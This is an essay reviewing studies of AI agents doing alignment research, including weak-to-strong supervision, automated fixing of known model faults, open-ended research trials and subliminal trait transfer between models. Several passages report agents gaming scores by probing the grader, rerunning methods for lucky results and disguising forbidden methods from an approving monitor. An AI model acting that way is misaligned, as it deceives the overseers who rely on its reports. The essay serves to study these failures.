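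MIRI also doubts that good behaviour in training would last. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of human appetites, which led our ancestors to eat healthy meals on the savannah but lead people to eat foods like Oreos now that these exist.

One critic of the book replied that people need only AI agents they can trust with long pieces of work, not an AI cleverer than humanity's geniuses. In its dilemma, MIRI also seems to treat ability as a single quantity, but an AI might be far better than people at running thousands of experiments and still be poor at planning a takeover. Whether that sort of ability is enough for alignment is partly an empirical question.

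MIRI also objects that nobody could check an AI's proposals. Yudkowsky's example is his own disagreement with Paul Christiano about alignment. Both men are honest, he says, yet onlookers spent ten years unable to decide which of them was right. They would find it even harder to judge an AI that might be lying. He makes an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, because people can tell whether its results are good.

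Checking proposals accurately matters more when they are easy to produce. Suppose AI researchers produce 10,000 alignment schemes, of which one works, and human reviewers accept a working scheme 90% of the time and a broken one 1% of the time. The reviewers will accept about 100 broken schemes, so an accepted scheme has less than a 1% chance of being the one that works. To raise that chance to 50%, they could accept no more than about one broken scheme in 11,000. Enhanced researchers could improve these odds by proposing better schemes or catching more of the broken ones. AI could do the same if people had a reliable way to train it to judge alignment work.

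### Weak supervisors and strong students

In the Superalignment team's 2023 experiments, researchers trained a stronger AI model on labels from a weaker one, some of which were wrong. According to the summary in *DC-W2S* (2026), a paper on biological reasoning, strong models can outperform their weak supervisors by drawing on their own better internal representations. Researchers call this "weak-to-strong generalisation", as opposed to the stronger model simply copying the weaker one's mistakes.

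Anthropic has since given the same research problem to AI agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

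PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score the student reaches with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.5 means the student reached 70%. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. In the example, the student would score 64.6% with the humans' best result and 79.4% with the agents'. Anthropic puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

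This is an impressive result, but the comparison somewhat favors the agents. They spent 800 hours on the problem and could invent methods freely, while the two people tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whatever happened to score well on that particular test. Their best method transferred to mathematics and coding problems, while another transferred to mathematics but not to coding. When Wen and colleagues adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they implemented it badly.

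The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. On mathematics problems, they ignored the teacher and chose the most common answer, which was often right. On coding problems, they ran the programs instead of judging them. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues caught these tricks because they knew what an honest solution should involve.

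People supervising a superintelligence would be in a worse position than the researchers who ran the experiment with the weak teacher. Those researchers had the correct labels, so they could calculate how much of the gap the student had closed. Nobody will have correct labels for questions that are beyond every human. A misaligned superintelligence would also have a reason to mislead its supervisors, which the student lacked.

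### Ten known faults

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the more practical job of correcting ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, seeking power, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents surveyed the research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each trial lasted about 30 minutes on one chip.

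Several rules made it harder for the agents to get a good score without fixing anything. The agents couldn't see the test questions or use a stronger model to generate training data. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although the ordinary average would be 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, though this check could have missed small losses.

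The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also helped on another test that the agents had not been told about, and the methods the researchers selected worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvement mostly persisted when an auditing tool, Petri, tested the models in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for fixing seven of the faults. Each person had up to eight hours, and Chen and colleagues implemented the proposals. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven faults, after the AI had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the AI closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and the humans closed 20%. On three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without harming the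 model's other abilities.

But the humans had only one attempt and never saw how their ideas performed. The AI's figure is also the best of roughly 150 methods. If all the methods were equally good and differed only through random noise in the tests, the best of 150 would look more than two and a half standard deviations better than average, while the best of four human ideas would look only about one better. The results on the unseen tests show that noise can't explain all of the AI's success, but a fair contest would have let the humans revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison.

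They also gave some agents human ideas as starting points. Thirty runs that began this way did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests the agents may not need experienced researchers to tell them what to try on faults that people can already measure. That weakens the case for enhancement on such problems, since a machine that costs about $4 an hour can search through possible fixes without exceptional insight.

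The agents cheated here as well. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most of which involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden method from the system that had to approve it. None of the cheating that the monitor caught produced a method that the study reported as a success. The monitor may have missed other cases, though, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

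The search was also fast because each trial was short. If five agents split 150 methods evenly, each runs 30 trials of 30 minutes, or 15 hours of training. But some faults may appear only after an AI has worked on a project for several days, and at three days a trial, the same search would take 90 days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could therefore fall behind research on making AI more capable, where developers get results more easily.

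### Research questions without a score

Besides improving a score, research requires deciding which question matters, what would answer it, and when to give up on an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested these abilities in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One asked how people can control the personas that language models adopt, a topic close to alignment. The other asked how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to powerful chips, and had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who had spent months on the questions then reviewed the results.

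The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, which surprised most of the project's collaborators. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas resembled their own, and found a few minor results interesting. But the agents then tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and built papers around whatever weak result was left. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

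The agents also made poor use of good criticism. They could send drafts to other AI systems for review, and these reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. Instead of rethinking the research, the agents added caveats until the paper could pass as honest. This differs from the failing that MIRI sees in human researchers, because the agents weren't especially overconfident about their results. They knew the work was weak but didn't improve it.

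Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues both used Claude Opus 4.8 in their experiments. The model could beat experienced researchers when a test showed whether a method worked, but it failed when it had to judge that for itself. Carlsmith would have predicted something like this. He divides research into three kinds: work to improve a measured score, ordinary empirical science, and conceptual work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He expects the first to be the easiest to automate and the last the hardest.

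Two papers are a very small sample, though, and two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 78%. The detailed reviews are more informative than the count, and a further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions reproduced nearly all the same failings. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could do considerably better. It would be unwise to base the case for enhanced humans on Opus 4.8's failures.

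More attempts would not solve the problem on their own, because experts would still have to find the good papers. If an agent wrote a good paper one time in twenty, a hundred attempts would give about five. If each review took two days, finding them would take 200 days of work from people who are already scarce.

### What one model passes to the next

Chen and colleagues also tried having one AI system align a more capable one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training, and had it try to correct all ten faults at once. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable, scoring 156 against 158 on a general index of AI ability. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on the Petri alignment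 audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%.

This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the step the staged version depends on, and it went fairly well. But Sonnet 5 was improving its results on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only ten faults people knew about. The early version of Opus 4.8 had already received some alignment training. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive a long period of further training on other tasks. The two models also differed only slightly in ability, and human researchers could still examine both.

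Companies are also using AI to train other models in practice. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page safety document does not mention this contribution, so outsiders would have had little information about what Sol had passed to Luna.

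A model can pass on traits to another model trained on its output, even when nobody intends it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes 2025 experiments in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers, which didn't mention cats. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, and could answer a question about its favourite animal with a cat pun. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and researchers have also found it in small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

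If training on numbers can pass on a fondness for cats, it might also pass on a more dangerous trait. People who carefully read everything an AI had written for its successor would see nothing wrong. More intelligent readers might not notice anything either, because the numbers contain no message to find. They would need to understand how training on the numbers changes the student model.

Researchers generally think the effect occurs only when the teacher and student share a base model, the version that developers start from before training it for particular purposes. If so, a developer could avoid the danger by using data only from models with a different base. But companies often build several models from one base, and a model trained on its own text always has the same base as its teacher. In the study of ten faults, about three-quarters of the methods used text that the faulty model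 had written itself. This worked on the faults the study measured, but the model may also have kept faults that nobody measured.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a way of retraining a model that uses less computation because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole system. If so, more thorough training might prevent it. OpenAI doesn't reveal how its retraining service works, so outsiders can properly investigate this explanation only in open models. For the argument about successors, it matters a great deal whether subliminal learning is specific to one technique or happens generally when one model is trained on another's output.

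### Errors that nobody notices

Alignment research done by AI systems could produce a convincing safety assessment that is wrong, even if the systems aren't scheming. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, raise this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They assume that the first AI researchers are honest enough not to sabotage the work, and they set aside the case in which AI and human researchers can't find a solution and know it.

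They think this could happen because alignment involves many tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one, or combining many pieces of evidence into a single estimate of risk. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a serious fault. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and miss the fault because of it, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%. Treating the studies as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of several hundred thousand.

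Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI. Developers train AI systems on human approval, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that human reviewers miss. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For instance, an AI system might give a secret honesty test a file name that reveals its purpose to the AI being tested. Some of the arguments AI systems make may also eventually be too difficult for people to follow.

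Enhanced humans would avoid some of these problems. They would differ from one another more than copies of a model do, and nobody would have trained them on millions of approving or disapproving judgements. Their mistakes would probably be more familiar. But arguments that others can't follow would still be a problem.

People could break hard judgements into easier ones, or have AI systems point out flaws in each other's work. Carlsmith doubts that these methods will always be enough. A large team of ordinary people probably couldn't evaluate new string theory research even if AI systems debated it in front of them, and physicists might be equally unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. But his approach only needs people to evaluate an alignment MVP, an AI system that works at roughly the level of the best humans. He hopes that such systems will do a huge amount of empirical research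 on interpretability and on methods of checking, and that people can then use the results to automate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

No experiment has tested that hope. Wen and colleagues had correct labels, Chen and colleagues had tests for known faults, and Kirgis and colleagues had experts who already understood the question. None of them studied a system that was better than humans at every kind of task, or a theory of alignment that experts disagreed about and had no agreed way to settle. Someone could give AI agents and unusually gifted people the same conceptual problem today, but the judges would disagree about who had done better.

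Carlsmith thinks AI systems that do alignment research could be useful even if they can't solve alignment, because their failure might persuade governments that the problem is very hard and that they should hold AI back and support enhancement. But people would have to recognise the failure. The errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues would look like success, and would give governments a reason to end a halt early.
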